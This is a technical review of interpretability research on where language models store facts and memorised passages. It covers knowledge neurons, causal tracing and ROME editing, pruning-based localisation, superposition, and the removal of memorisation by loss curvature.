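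Testing for necessity also picks out components that aren't specific to the fact. The model needs the embedding of "Ireland" to answer the question, but it needs the same embedding for every other question about Ireland.

Sufficiency depends on the rest of the model, as the entity cells showed. A neuron that promotes "Dublin" after any text would also pass a sufficiency test, so researchers need to check specificity too. The result depends on which other facts they compare against. Neurons that respond to capitals in general would look specific when compared with facts about chemistry, but not when compared with the capital of France.

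How stable the results are depends partly on the search method. A noisy method can return different neurons for two wordings even if the model uses the same ones for both.

Neurons with all four properties might still only help retrieve the fact, not store it. To test whether a search finds stored information, researchers need a case where they know which weights hold it.

### Planting sentences in known weights

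In *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023) made models memorise sentences using chosen neurons, so they knew exactly which neurons a search should return. They took 156 sentences defining things that became well known in 2021, such as the Gamma variant of the coronavirus, and used models trained on older data. For each sentence, they took a separate copy of the model, picked a small random share of the neurons across all layers, and trained only those neurons' output weights until the model had memorised the sentence.

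They compared five search methods:

- Activations uses how active each neuron is.
- Integrated gradients is the method Dai and colleagues used to find knowledge neurons.
- Zero-Out removes one neuron at a time and measures the damage.
- Slimming and Hard Concrete come from network pruning. Both learn a multiplier for every neuron, trying to keep the memorised text intact while pushing most multipliers towards zero.

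All five localisation methods did far better than random selection, and the two pruning methods did best. In one test, the researchers planted each sentence in 0.1% of the neurons and used each method to select 0.5% of the neurons in every layer. Hard Concrete found more than 80% of the correct neurons in three of four models, whereas a random selection would find about 0.5% of them.

These methods can therefore find stored information when a small set of neurons holds all of it. The experiment guarantees that condition, but ordinary training does not, because it can change every weight in the model. The methods found a larger share of the correct neurons when the sentence was stored in 0.1% of the model's neurons than when it was stored in 1%, so their success may be weak evidence that they can find information a model has spread more widely.

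### Deleting passages learned in ordinary training

Chang and colleagues also tested the methods on passages that models had memorised during their original training. Nobody knows where a model stores these passages, so the researchers removed the neurons each method selected and measured how many tokens the model still predicted correctly. They supplied the correct preceding text at each step so that an early mistake would not affect later predictions.

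The table shows how many percentage points accuracy fell after removing 0.5% of the neurons. In each cell, the first number is for the target passage and the second is the average for other memorised passages.

| Method | GPT-2 XL | Pythia-2.8B | Pythia-6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | 57.1 / 4.8 | 53.2 / 10.5 | 57.7 / 14.7 |
| Slimming | 57.8 / 6.4 | 45.1 / 7.0 | 48.7 / 11.3 |
| Integrated gradients | 40.8 / 3.4 | 30.3 / 2.1 | 32.3 / 4.9 |
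| Activations | 29.5 / 4.7 | 25.5 / 6.1 | 26.8 / 8.1 |
| Random neurons | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.3 / 0.3 | 0.2 / 0.2 |

This is good evidence that the neurons are necessary for recalling the target passage, because removing the same number of random neurons did almost nothing. The evidence that they are specific to that passage is weaker. Every method harmed other memorised passages more than random removal did, and the methods that erased the target best usually did the most damage elsewhere.

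Some of that extra damage comes from how much a method erases. In Pythia-6.9B, removing only the 0.1% of neurons selected by Hard Concrete lowered the score by 29.2 points on the target and 3.8 on other passages. Removing 0.5% with integrated gradients gave a similar result, so the two methods are about equally specific in this model when they erase a similar amount.

Removing the neurons for one postal address from GPT-2 XL often harmed its recall of other addresses, and similar interference occurred among passages from poems, Shakespeare and the Bible. Chang and colleagues suggest that Hard Concrete may fail to isolate the right neurons, or that the model may use the same neurons for related passages. If the neurons are shared, no method could find a set that serves only one passage.

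Even the successful selections are large. In GPT-2 XL, 0.5% of the neurons is about 1,500 for a single passage, and the model still predicted many of the passage's tokens correctly without them. The selections also had to cover many layers. Removing the same number of neurons from a single layer erased much less of the target passage, except in the first layer, where it also badly harmed recall of the other passages.

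Zero-Out directly measures the effect of removing each neuron on its own, yet it erased less than the pruning methods, which evaluate many neurons together. As the example with two sets of neurons would suggest, the effect of removing one neuron poorly predicts the effect of removing hundreds.

Researchers hope to use localisation methods to make models forget private or copyrighted text. *Mitigating Memorization in Language Models* tested earlier strategies for doing this, including those of Chang and colleagues, and found that most trade speed against effectiveness. Its own method, Balanced Subnet, did better on several measures. In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) argue that the benefit of changing only selected weights is still uncertain, because earlier studies did not thoroughly measure how much other knowledge the model loses.

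### Causal tracing and the best place to edit

If a search finds where a model stores a fact, that should also be a good place to change the fact. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this assumption for causal tracing, a form of activation patching. For the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of", causal tracing works as follows:

1. Run the model normally and record the probability of "Seattle", which is 0.923.
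2. Add random noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle" and run the model again. The probability falls to 0.001.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore the original activations at one position in a few neighbouring layers.
4. Calculate how much of the lost probability returns.

The tracing effect is

(p_restored − p_noisy) / (p_original − p_noisy).

If restoring the outputs of five MLP blocks raised the probability of "Seattle" to 0.40, the effect would be (0.400 − 0.001) / (0.923 − 0.001), or 0.43. For each layer, Hase and colleagues used the position with the largest effect.

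They compared these effects with the success of ROME, an editing method that changes the output weights of one MLP block. ROME treats these weights as an associative memory and adds one link between two vectors, like one term in the formula for storing a transition table. They used ROME to make GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights and 28 layers, give false answers to 652 questions that it had answered correctly. They scored each edit by how much it raised the probability of the new answer, as a share of the largest possible increase.

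Layer 6 is the usual place for these edits, because tracing effects are largest on average in fairly early layers. The correlation between a fact's tracing effect at layer 6 and the success of an edit there was −0.13, but it should be positive if tracing showed where to edit. In most other layers the correlation was close to zero.

When the researchers pooled the results from different layers, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success. Adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

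ROME's average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last, so there was little variation within most layers for tracing to explain. The large influence of the layer probably comes mainly from the poor results at the last one.

However, the conclusion also held for three other editing methods and for other goals, such as erasing a fact or making the model more confident of it. In these tests, tracing never explained more than a further 3.2% of the variance. It helped most when the edit had to restore the correct answer to a prompt with a noisy entity name, a task that closely copies the tracing procedure. Even then, always editing the same fairly early layer worked better than using the tracing results to choose a layer for each fact.

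Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact, although only some of them do. Because every block adds to the residual stream, an edit in one layer may override what other layers contribute. Causal tracing can still correctly identify where the model carries information about the entity. It measures activations during a run, and these activations may contain information that the model retrieved from weights in an earlier layer.

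Dai and colleagues' choice of control is a further reason to doubt that the neurons they rewrote had stored the old answers. They compared their edits with edits to random neurons, which are mostly inactive on the question. Neurons from other layers that were as active as the rewritten ones would have been a stricter control.

*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* reaches a similar conclusion by looking for the best possible edit at a chosen location. It gives an example in which the evidence from edits looks strong although localisation clearly fails. A fair control would therefore optimise edits at random locations just as carefully.

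### Facts or patterns of words

Whether a knowledge neuron matters and what it encodes are separate questions. Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, applied Dai and colleagues' method to grammar. To fill the blank in "Carl cures ____ horses", a model has to choose "those" over "that", much as it has to choose Ottawa over Vienna as Canada's capital.

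The search found one neuron for "this" and "that" and another for "these" and "those". Suppressing the first made singular words less likely and plural words more likely, and suppressing the second did the opposite. Suppressing them also changed the probability of words such as "scattered", which does not express number. Niu and colleagues conclude that the neurons reflect which words tend to occur together, rather than grammatical number.

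The neurons for grammar and for facts were in the same range of layers and had similar statistics. Editing the grammar neurons changed probabilities but seldom changed the model's choice. On four sets of sentences, accuracy fell by only 2.0 to 5.2 percentage points.

Niu and colleagues also tested how a ROME edit affects a model's outputs on related prompts. They edited GPT-2 XL to complete "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome" instead of "Ottawa". The edited model still completed "Ottawa is the capital of" with "Canada" and "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy". Another edit changed the model's advice for a toothache to seeing a lawyer, but its advice for "tooth pain" was still to see a dentist.

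The failure with "tooth pain" is the more serious problem for localisation, because it shows that the edit depended on one word. The failure in the reverse direction is expected if the model stores transitions. In a transition matrix, changing the probability of moving from X to Y does not affect the probability of moving from Y to X. A model could likewise store the two directions of a fact separately, so editing one would not necessarily change the other.

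Niu and colleagues say that the patterns in MLP neurons do not constitute knowledge. Whether they are right depends partly on how much a model must be able to do with a fact to count as knowing it. Their results are strong evidence against neurons that store a fact in a form the model can use in every context, but much weaker evidence against neurons that store an association between particular words, which is closer to what a transition neuron would do. The similar statistics for grammar and facts do not rule out neurons that store associations, because a model could store both grammar and facts that way.

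### Different neurons for different wordings

Dai and colleagues kept only the neurons that most wordings of a fact had in common, so their method could not show how much the rest differed. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Localization*, measured this directly. They ran a separate search for each wording and calculated

consistency = neurons found for more than one wording / all neurons found.

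If three wordings lead to the sets {a, b, c}, {a, d, e} and {f, g}, only neuron a appears in more than one set, so the consistency is 1/7, or 0.14. The measure is lenient because a neuron does not have to appear for every wording.

The researchers called a fact inconsistent if its score was below a fixed threshold. The table gives the results for three language models. The last two columns use the method of Dai and colleagues.

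| Model | Inconsistent facts, method of Dai and colleagues | Inconsistent facts, all three methods agree | Average score of consistent facts | Average score of inconsistent facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 44% | 42% | 0.21 | 0.03 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 60% | 55% | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| LLaMA3-8B | 84% | 77% | 0.16 | 0.03 |

The shares depend on the threshold. When the threshold was calculated from the distribution of scores, all three methods agreed on 53% of facts in GPT-2 and 70% in each of the LLaMA models. The scores are more informative than the shares, because they show that even for facts that count as consistent, only about a fifth of the neurons appeared for more than one wording.

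Some of this instability could come from the searches. The three methods agree closely, but all are versions of integrated gradients, so they may share the same errors.

Chen and colleagues therefore also edited the neurons. In LLaMA3-8B, they erased the neurons for one wording of a fact by setting the corresponding weights to zero. The erasure's success on other wordings, scored from 0 to 1, was 0.30 for consistent facts and 0.04 for inconsistent ones. Erasing the neurons for all wordings raised the score for inconsistent facts to 0.40, but it also roughly doubled the model's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts the next token) on ordinary text.

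One proposed alternative is query localisation, in which the neurons belong to a particular question and attention selects them when the model reads it. In support of this, weakening the strongest attention scores for a question reduced the activation of that question's neurons and the probability of the answer. The activation of neurons for other wordings of the question changed little.

The role of attention is plausible but unsurprising, because an MLP block at the end of a question depends on attention for information about earlier words. The lack of change in the other neurons is also less informative than it seems because, according to Chen and colleagues, those neurons are already barely active for this question.

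Another experiment by Chen and colleagues complicates the claim that inconsistent facts have no common neurons. They ranked neurons by average score across wordings, minus a penalty for variation, as Cao and colleagues did for their multilingual models. The table compares the three selections for inconsistent facts in LLaMA3-8B.

| Neurons erased | Success on other wordings | Increase in perplexity |
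|---|---|---|
| Found for one wording | 0.04 | 5% |
| Found for any wording | 0.40 | 105% |
| High and consistent scores | 0.30 | 9% |

The last selection achieves most of the effect of the largest one with much less damage. So even facts that fail the consistency test seem to have some neurons that matter for several wordings, and a search based on one wording tends to miss them. This supports a weaker form of localisation, in which different questions about a fact share only some of their neurons.

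### Memorised exceptions across layers

Published results disagree about which layers matter, although searching by layer might be more reliable than searching by neuron because it does not require choosing between similar neurons. Dankers and Titov (2024), in *Generalisation First, Memorisation Second?*, tested four localisation methods on 12 classification tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a film review. They trained four small language models with 12 layers each and gave 15% of the training examples wrong labels, which the models could only memorise.

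Two of the methods change the model. Layer swapping replaces layers with those of a model trained on the correct labels. Layer retraining resets layers to their state before the model was trained on the wrong labels, then retrains them on correctly labelled examples. If the model then forgets the wrong labels, those layers probably mattered for memorising them. The third method calculates which layers would have to change most for the model to forget the wrong labels. The fourth trains a classifier on each layer's activations to tell memorised examples from normal ones.

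Like Chang and colleagues, they first checked the methods on cases with a known answer. They let only two layers change during training on the task with wrong labels, then tested whether each method could identify those layers. Swapping and retraining were nearly always right. The other two methods ranked a correct layer first just over 60% of the time, compared with about 17% for a random guess.

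When all layers could learn the wrong labels, no single layer held them. Changing even the most important layer usually caused less than 15% as much forgetting as changing all 12. In two tasks the researchers examined closely, they had to change 7 to 10 neighbouring layers to cause as much forgetting as changing all 12.

Early layers generally mattered more than late ones, but the pattern depended on the task. Late layers were more important in tasks where the model generalised well to new examples. This may help explain why earlier studies disagreed, since they looked at different kinds of memorisation.

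Early layers can be important without storing more than later ones. Dankers and Titov followed the activations of mislabelled examples through the network and found that they moved gradually from the correct class to the wrong one. Intervening early stops this movement before it has gone far. Replacing the first six layers prevented it in every task, while replacing the last six did so in only a few.

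The results cover groups of examples, so individual labels could be more localised than the average. Memorising a wrong label also differs from memorising a fact or a passage, because the model has to override an answer it would otherwise get right. This may require changes in many layers.

### What remains of the localisation claim

The critics have mostly tested the strong claim that a few fixed neurons store one fact and nothing else. Their evidence fits weaker claims better. For example, localisation may hold for only some facts. With Dai and colleagues' method, more than half of the facts in GPT-2 passed the consistency test, although the test was lenient. Chen and colleagues speculate that these are the facts a model has learned best.

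Localisation may also hold for larger sets of components. The 0.5% of neurons selected by Hard Concrete affected the target passage much more than other passages, though they were not exclusive to it. Such a set may help researchers remove a passage, but it is not necessarily the only place where the model stores the text.

A third possibility is that the methods find the parts of a model that access information instead of the parts that store it. Entity cells and the results of Hase and colleagues both fit this explanation. Restoring activations at an entity's name can bring back an answer because later layers need the entity's identity to produce it, wherever the answer is stored.

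Eichin and colleagues offer a different kind of evidence for storage by examining how memorisation develops during training. At saved checkpoints of the Pythia models, they calculated how much a training update on a passage would improve the model's prediction of that passage through each layer's weights. For memorised passages, these updates were unusually well aligned with the changes that would improve the prediction, particularly in the lower layers. They also used influence early in training to choose which weights to change when removing memorised passages.

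This connects where training writes information with where the final model needs it, which neither ablation nor editing can do alone. But the researchers did not have the original record of every update, so they simulated updates at the checkpoints. They also studied verbatim passages, which models may store differently from facts that appear in the training data in many wordings.

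## Why memorised information spreads over many neurons

The searches for memorised passages mostly found hundreds or thousands of neurons, many of which also affected other passages. The methods may partly explain this, but a network often has too few neurons to have a separate one for each memorised item. The Markov task makes it possible to count the items.

### More rows than neurons

The last MLP block of the network that Gibson and colleagues trained has 256 neurons. Each chain has ten rows, so there are enough neurons for one per row only up to about 25 chains.

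| Chains | Rows | Neurons in the last MLP block per row |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40 | 6.4 |
| 25 | 250 | 1.0 |
| 64 | 640 | 0.4 |
| 256 | 2,560 | 0.1 |

The network started to leave some chains unmemorised only when there were more than roughly 256. At that point, there are ten rows for every neuron in the last block, or five per neuron if the rows are stored across both blocks.

One neuron's output weights cannot store ten unrelated rows. Apart from their effect on normalisation, these 64 weights affect the predicted probabilities only through the nine differences between the ten logits. At nine numbers per neuron, the output weights of all 256 neurons provide 2,304 numbers, while the 2,560 rows contain 23,040. Adding the block's 16,384 input weights gives 18,688, which is still too few to store the rows exactly.

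The network must therefore store part of the information in earlier components, keep only approximate rows, or do both. A chain can count as memorised even if its rows are approximate, because the network only has to predict it slightly better than bigram generalisation does.

The last block can write more rows than it has neurons because several neurons fire at once and the network adds their logits. In the three-state example, three neurons that each raise one state's logit could write any row. For instance, activations of 0, 1.95 and 0.69 would give (0.1, 0.7, 0.2). None of these neurons matches a typical row. The rows are encoded only in how strongly each neuron fires for each combination of chain and state.

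Each neuron's activation depends on a single weighted sum of its inputs, so a handful of neurons cannot take the correct values for thousands of combinations. The network needs many neurons that correct one another's errors. This fits the finding that the decoder limits how many chains a network can memorise, and Park and colleagues' observation that they had to sum more neurons to approximate a row when the network had trained on more chains.

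### Eight names in six neurons

A small network that recognises the names of eight famous athletes shows how neurons can share facts. It receives a first name and a last name and must accept "Peyton Manning" but reject "Peyton Ruth". Eight neurons, one per athlete, would work, but a hand-built network needs only six.

Each of the six neurons covers four of the eight athletes, and a different set of three neurons covers each athlete. A neuron receives 1 if the first name belongs to one of its athletes and another 1 if the last name does. It subtracts 1, so it fires only if both names belong to its athletes. The network adds the six activations, subtracts 2.5 and accepts the name if the result is positive.

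| Name | Neurons that fire | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peyton Manning | 1, 3 and 5 | 0.5 | Accepted |
| Peyton Ruth | 1 and 3 | −0.5 | Rejected |
| Babe Jordan | None | −2.5 | Rejected |

This is superposition. Neuron 1 also fires for some false names, but no false name activates three neurons. The number of neurons saved grows with the number of people, since each doubling requires only two more neurons, so twelve are enough for 64 people.

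Removing neuron 1 lowers the score of its four athletes from 0.5 to −0.5, so the network rejects all four but still accepts the other four. An ablation would correctly show that the network needs this neuron to recognise Peyton Manning, but no neuron is used only for him. The individual weights are more specific. Setting only the weight from "Peyton" to neuron 1 to zero stops the network from recognising Peyton Manning, while it still recognises everyone else.

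When researchers trained a six-neuron network on the same task, only a couple of neurons worked this way. Others formed pairs that used a method with no superposition. For example, "Babe" might have the value 1 and "Ruth" −1, while "Peyton" has 2 and "Manning" −2. A correct name adds up to zero, whereas "Peyton Ruth" adds up to 1. One neuron in the pair fires when the sum is positive and the other when it is negative, and either one firing counts against the name. Two neurons can check any number of names this way, as long as no two people share a first or last name.

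The number of facts a neuron can hold is therefore not fixed. However, the second method produces the same result for every correct name, so later layers could not use that result to look up which sport the person plays. A stored transition matrix also needs a separate output for each combination of chain and state. Such tasks need something closer to the first method, in which the set of active neurons identifies the item.

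Sharing neurons also causes interference, because a neuron that fires for one item can add unwanted logits for another. This may explain why switching off the neurons for one relation, such as a company's founder, can improve a language model's recall of facts with a different relation.

### The Fact Finding study

In *Fact Finding*, the best-known attempt to explain factual recall neuron by neuron, Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023) studied how Pythia 2.8B, a language model with 2.8 billion weights, recalls which sport an athlete plays. Using 1,500 real athletes, they found that five MLP layers, with about 50,000 neurons in total, could look up the sport from the two tokens of a name. They could show where the lookup happened but not how the neurons carried it out.

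A shortage of neurons explains this failure less directly than it explains the one in the Markov network. The five layers have about 33 neurons for every athlete in the study, but they also process every other kind of text, so the number available for athletes is unknown.

In a companion piece, the Google DeepMind team argued that pure memorisation leaves nothing to interpret between the input and the answer. They distinguish two kinds of features. A microfeature describes one example or a few closely related ones, such as "is Michael Jordan". A macrofeature describes many examples, such as "the first name is George". Their argument has three steps:

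1. In a pure memorisation task, knowing some answers does not help to predict others.
2. Such a task therefore has no macrofeatures that help to find the answer, because any that did would also help with new examples.
3. The intermediate results that determine the answer can then only be combinations of microfeatures, with no simpler meaning.

For example, a neuron might output 3 for LeBron James, 1 for Aaron Judge and other values for everyone else. No description of the neuron is shorter than the full list of these values. Each neuron is therefore a lookup table, and the network adds these tables together so that the correct sport gets the highest total.

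The argument applies well to random transition matrices, whose rows are independent by design, but it covers only the row lookup. Before that lookup, the memorising Markov network computes two meaningful intermediate results, the chain and the current state. Entity cells suggest that some language models likewise identify an entity before they retrieve facts about it.

The argument also allows for a neuron that fires for only one athlete, because "is Michael Jordan" is a clear microfeature. It rules out meaningful features shared by many facts, and most facts cannot have their own neuron because there are far more facts than neurons. Together, these points predict neurons that respond to long lists of items with nothing in common, which is what researchers usually find when a network stores many unrelated items.

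Few real tasks are pure memorisation. The Google DeepMind team describe an intermediate type, "memorisation with rules of thumb", such as forming English plurals, where adding "s" works for most nouns but a model has to memorise "children". Even an athlete's last name gives some information about their sport. Researchers can look for neurons that implement such rules, but the model still has to look up the exceptions.

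The team also considered whether each neuron might be a weak, independent guess at the answer. Suppose each of 100 neurons adds 0.1 on average to the correct sport's lead over a rival, with a standard deviation of 0.3. A single neuron increases the correct sport's lead only 63% of the time. The sum has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 3, so all 100 together are wrong in about 1 in 2,300 cases. Removing any one of them would hardly matter. However, this idea has many close variants, and the team saw no efficient way to search through them.

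They suggested using the training data instead to explain memorised facts, asking why a model gives an answer rather than how. Eichin and colleagues later took this kind of approach in their work on the training of Pythia models.

### Redundancy and compensation

Even when there is room to keep a memorised item in one neuron, training often doesn't favour doing so, because spreading the item over several neurons can give the same predictions and the same weight penalty. For example, suppose a neuron has an input weight of 2, an output weight of 2, and a nonlinear function that leaves positive values unchanged. For an input of 1, it outputs 4. Four such neurons with input and output weights of 1 also output 4 in total. Weight decay penalises the sum of squared weights, which is 8 in both cases (2² + 2² for the single neuron and 4 × (1² + 1²) for the four).

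Removing one of four such copies lowers the output by a quarter. Other forms of redundancy can hide even more of a component's contribution, because the rest of the network may behave differently after the ablation.

In the earlier example, removing one set of neurons cut the logit lead of "Dublin" from 6 to 2 and its probability to 0.88, assuming nothing else changed. But neurons in later layers receive the altered residual stream. If some of them then add 2.5 to the lead, the probability falls only to 0.99, even though the removed neurons had supplied two-thirds of the original lead.

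The final normalisation can compensate for removing a set of neurons even if there are no backup neurons. Suppose the residual stream has a standard deviation of 3, and the set contributes 5 of the variance of 9, independently of everything else. Removing the set reduces the standard deviation to 2, so every remaining contribution to the logits grows by half, and the remaining lead is 3 instead of 2.

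A component can therefore matter even if ablating it has only a small effect. To measure its direct contribution, researchers can ablate it while holding the later activations and the standard deviation at their original values. They can then repeat the ablation without holding those values fixed. If the effect is large the first time and small the second, other parts of the network are compensating.

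### Removing weights instead of neurons

In the network for athletes' names, changing one weight erased one name, whereas removing one neuron erased four. Interventions on the weights of language models can also be very small. Eichin and colleagues studied 64 memorised passages in each Pythia model. Half of the passages occurred more than five times in the training data, and the rest occurred five times or fewer. They counted a passage as memorised if the model reproduced 32 tokens exactly.

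They ranked the weights by adding up each one's influence on the memorised passages over the saved checkpoints, then set the highest-ranking weights to zero in the final model. In Pythia-1B, when they used influences from the first 2,000 steps, zeroing 0.02% of the weights removed nearly all the memorised passages. With influences from later in training, zeroing 0.002% was enough, or roughly 20,000 of the model's billion weights. The smaller interventions raised the loss by less than 0.1 on passages the model had not memorised.

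Exact reproduction is easy to disrupt. If an intervention left each token with a 90% chance of being correct, independently of the others, the model would reproduce only about 3% (0.9³²) of memorised 32-token passages exactly, even though most of the text would still be in the weights.

The location of the zeroed weights also suggests that many of them help retrieve passages instead of storing them. Most were in the attention layers, although the updates that reduced the passages' loss were most concentrated in the MLP layers. In models with up to a billion weights, intervening on a single attention head stopped the recall. A head that affects dozens of unrelated passages is more likely to be part of a shared retrieval mechanism than to store them all. The head that Stoehr and colleagues found to attend to rare words could play a similar role.

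Parts of the model with high influence during training were not always specific to memorisation either. The input embeddings ranked very high, but zeroing weights there damaged the model's general predictions as fast as its memorised passages. Eichin and colleagues concluded that the embeddings' influence is a by-product of training and excluded them from the main interventions.

Eichin and colleagues also explain how some passages survive in shared weights. Updates on the rest of the training data tended to push the model away from the frequently repeated passages, particularly in the lower layers, so the model needed repetition to keep them. For the rarer passages, the same updates were neutral on average. They conclude that the model stores these rarer passages in parts of the weight space that other training data hardly affects.

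### Directions that few examples use

Such parts of weight space need not correspond to individual neurons or weights. In the network for names, three weights connect the input "Peyton" to three neurons, and removing them together would erase only Peyton Manning. Changing these weights together is a direction in weight space, a fixed pattern of changes to several weights at once. A language model represents each name as a pattern across the whole residual stream instead of giving it a separate unit, so the corresponding direction can involve every weight in a matrix.

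*From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya et al., 2025) looks for such directions by measuring curvature, which is how sharply the loss rises as the weights move away from their trained values. Earlier work had linked memorised examples with high curvature, because a small change in the weights can destroy an exact memory. But different examples are sensitive to different directions, so a direction that matters for only one example can have low curvature when averaged over many. Suppose a direction that implements grammar has a curvature of 1 for each of 1,000 passages, and a direction that stores one passage has a curvature of 100 for that passage and 0 for the rest. The average curvature is 1 for the grammar direction and 0.1 for the direction that stores the passage.

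Directions that are sharp for one example can therefore be nearly flat on average. Merullo and colleagues use this to separate them, without having to label any passages as memorised:

1. Run the model on about 20 million tokens. For one weight matrix W, record the inputs and the gradients of the loss at its output.
2. Find the main patterns in the inputs, v₁, v₂ and so on, with strengths μ₁, μ₂ and so on. Do the same for the gradients, giving patterns uᵢ with strengths λᵢ.
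3. Split W into components, one for each pair of patterns:

   W = Σᵢ Σⱼ (uᵢᵀ W vⱼ) · uᵢ vⱼᵀ

4. Estimate the curvature of each component as λᵢ · μⱼ.
5. Keep the components with the highest curvature until they account for a chosen share of the total, and set the others to zero.

Each component responds to one pattern in the input and passes it on to many neurons. For example, multiplying each of two gradient strengths, 4 and 1, by each of two input strengths, 9 and 1, gives four components with curvatures of 36, 9, 4 and 1. The first accounts for 72% of the total, so a target of 60% would require keeping only that component.

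The strength of an input pattern depends on how often it occurs. In the network for names, an athlete who appears ten times as often would have an input pattern ten times as strong. So removing low-curvature components would tend to erase the rarest names first.

### What the edit removes

Merullo and colleagues first tested the method on image classifiers trained with random labels for 10% of the images. Before the edit, the model gave the memorised wrong label for 81.6% of these images. Afterwards, it did so for 3.5% and gave the true label for 66.5%. Its accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%. This is strong evidence for the separation, because the model could learn the random labels only by memorising them, and it kept its general ability to classify images after the edit.

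They then edited three MLP layers of OLMo-2 7B, an open language model. They compared this with Balanced Subnet, which uses examples of memorised text to learn which individual weights to remove. They also tried a singular value decomposition, which uses no data and orders directions by how strongly the weight matrix acts along them. The table shows how many memorised texts each edited model still reproduced exactly. Balanced Subnet had trained on other passages from the same source as the first group, but on none of the historical quotations.

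| Method | Training passages | Historical quotations | Perplexity on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.0 |
| Balanced Subnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.6 |
| Singular value decomposition | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.5 |
| Curvature | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.8 |

Removing directions worked much better than removing individual weights on the kind of text that Balanced Subnet had not trained on. In this model, using curvature worked only slightly better than using the singular value decomposition. The difference was larger in a version with a billion weights, where 27.7% of the quotations remained with curvature and 39.6% with the singular value decomposition.

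Counting only exact matches slightly exaggerates the effect here too. After the curvature edit, the model still reproduced 23.8% of the quotations with at least three-quarters of the tokens in place. The edit also raised perplexity by 20%, so it removed more than memorised passages. The method does not need labels to find the directions, but the researchers used known memorised passages to choose which layers to edit.

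Memorised and ordinary text activate both low-curvature and high-curvature directions, but to different degrees. In one layer, memorised text activated the half of the directions with the lowest curvature 23% more strongly than ordinary text, while ordinary text activated the tenth with the highest curvature 26% more strongly than memorised text. The effects on other tasks also vary in degree, and are given here as the share of the original performance that remained after the edit.

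| Task | Performance kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with a source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions without a source | 74–86% |
| Arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

Facts fall between passages and reasoning, and their frequency seems to matter. Accuracy hardly changed for the most common relations, such as a country's largest city, but fell by 78% for the rarest, such as a company's chief executive. A fact that appears in many contexts may use directions that the model also uses for other things.

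Arithmetic is harder to classify as memorised or general. In one word problem, the edited model reasoned exactly as before but gave 20 + 80 + 160 as 220. The original model may have memorised sums, or it may compute them with a precise mechanism that it uses for little else. One such mechanism is the circuit that adds numbers by rotation, which follows a general rule but would be of no use for most text. Merullo and colleagues leave both explanations open. Low curvature therefore identifies what a model rarely uses, which includes most memorised text but may also include specialised rules.

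Curvature may also fail to identify individual memories. *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) studies image generators and measures curvature with respect to the inputs instead of the weights. During training, the curvature for training images diverged from the curvature for new images when the model began to memorise. However, the curvature for a single image did not reflect how often the model copied it.

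### Sparse features

Sparse autoencoders offer another alternative to analysing individual neurons, because only a few of their features are active at a time. In the network for names, a good autoencoder could assign one feature to each athlete, even though every neuron responds to four. It is still unclear whether this works for memorised facts in language models. Sparse features and neurons scored about the same in the comparison by Ye and colleagues, but the benchmarks did not test whether either could isolate a memorised item.

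If the Google DeepMind argument is right, autoencoders are of limited use for facts that have nothing in common, because they need a separate feature for each one. The result is a lookup table with clearer labels. Such a feature would show when the model is processing an athlete, but not which weights connect the athlete to a sport. A fair test would erase the same passages from copies of one model, using neurons, sparse features and weight directions separately, then compare how many other passages each method damaged.
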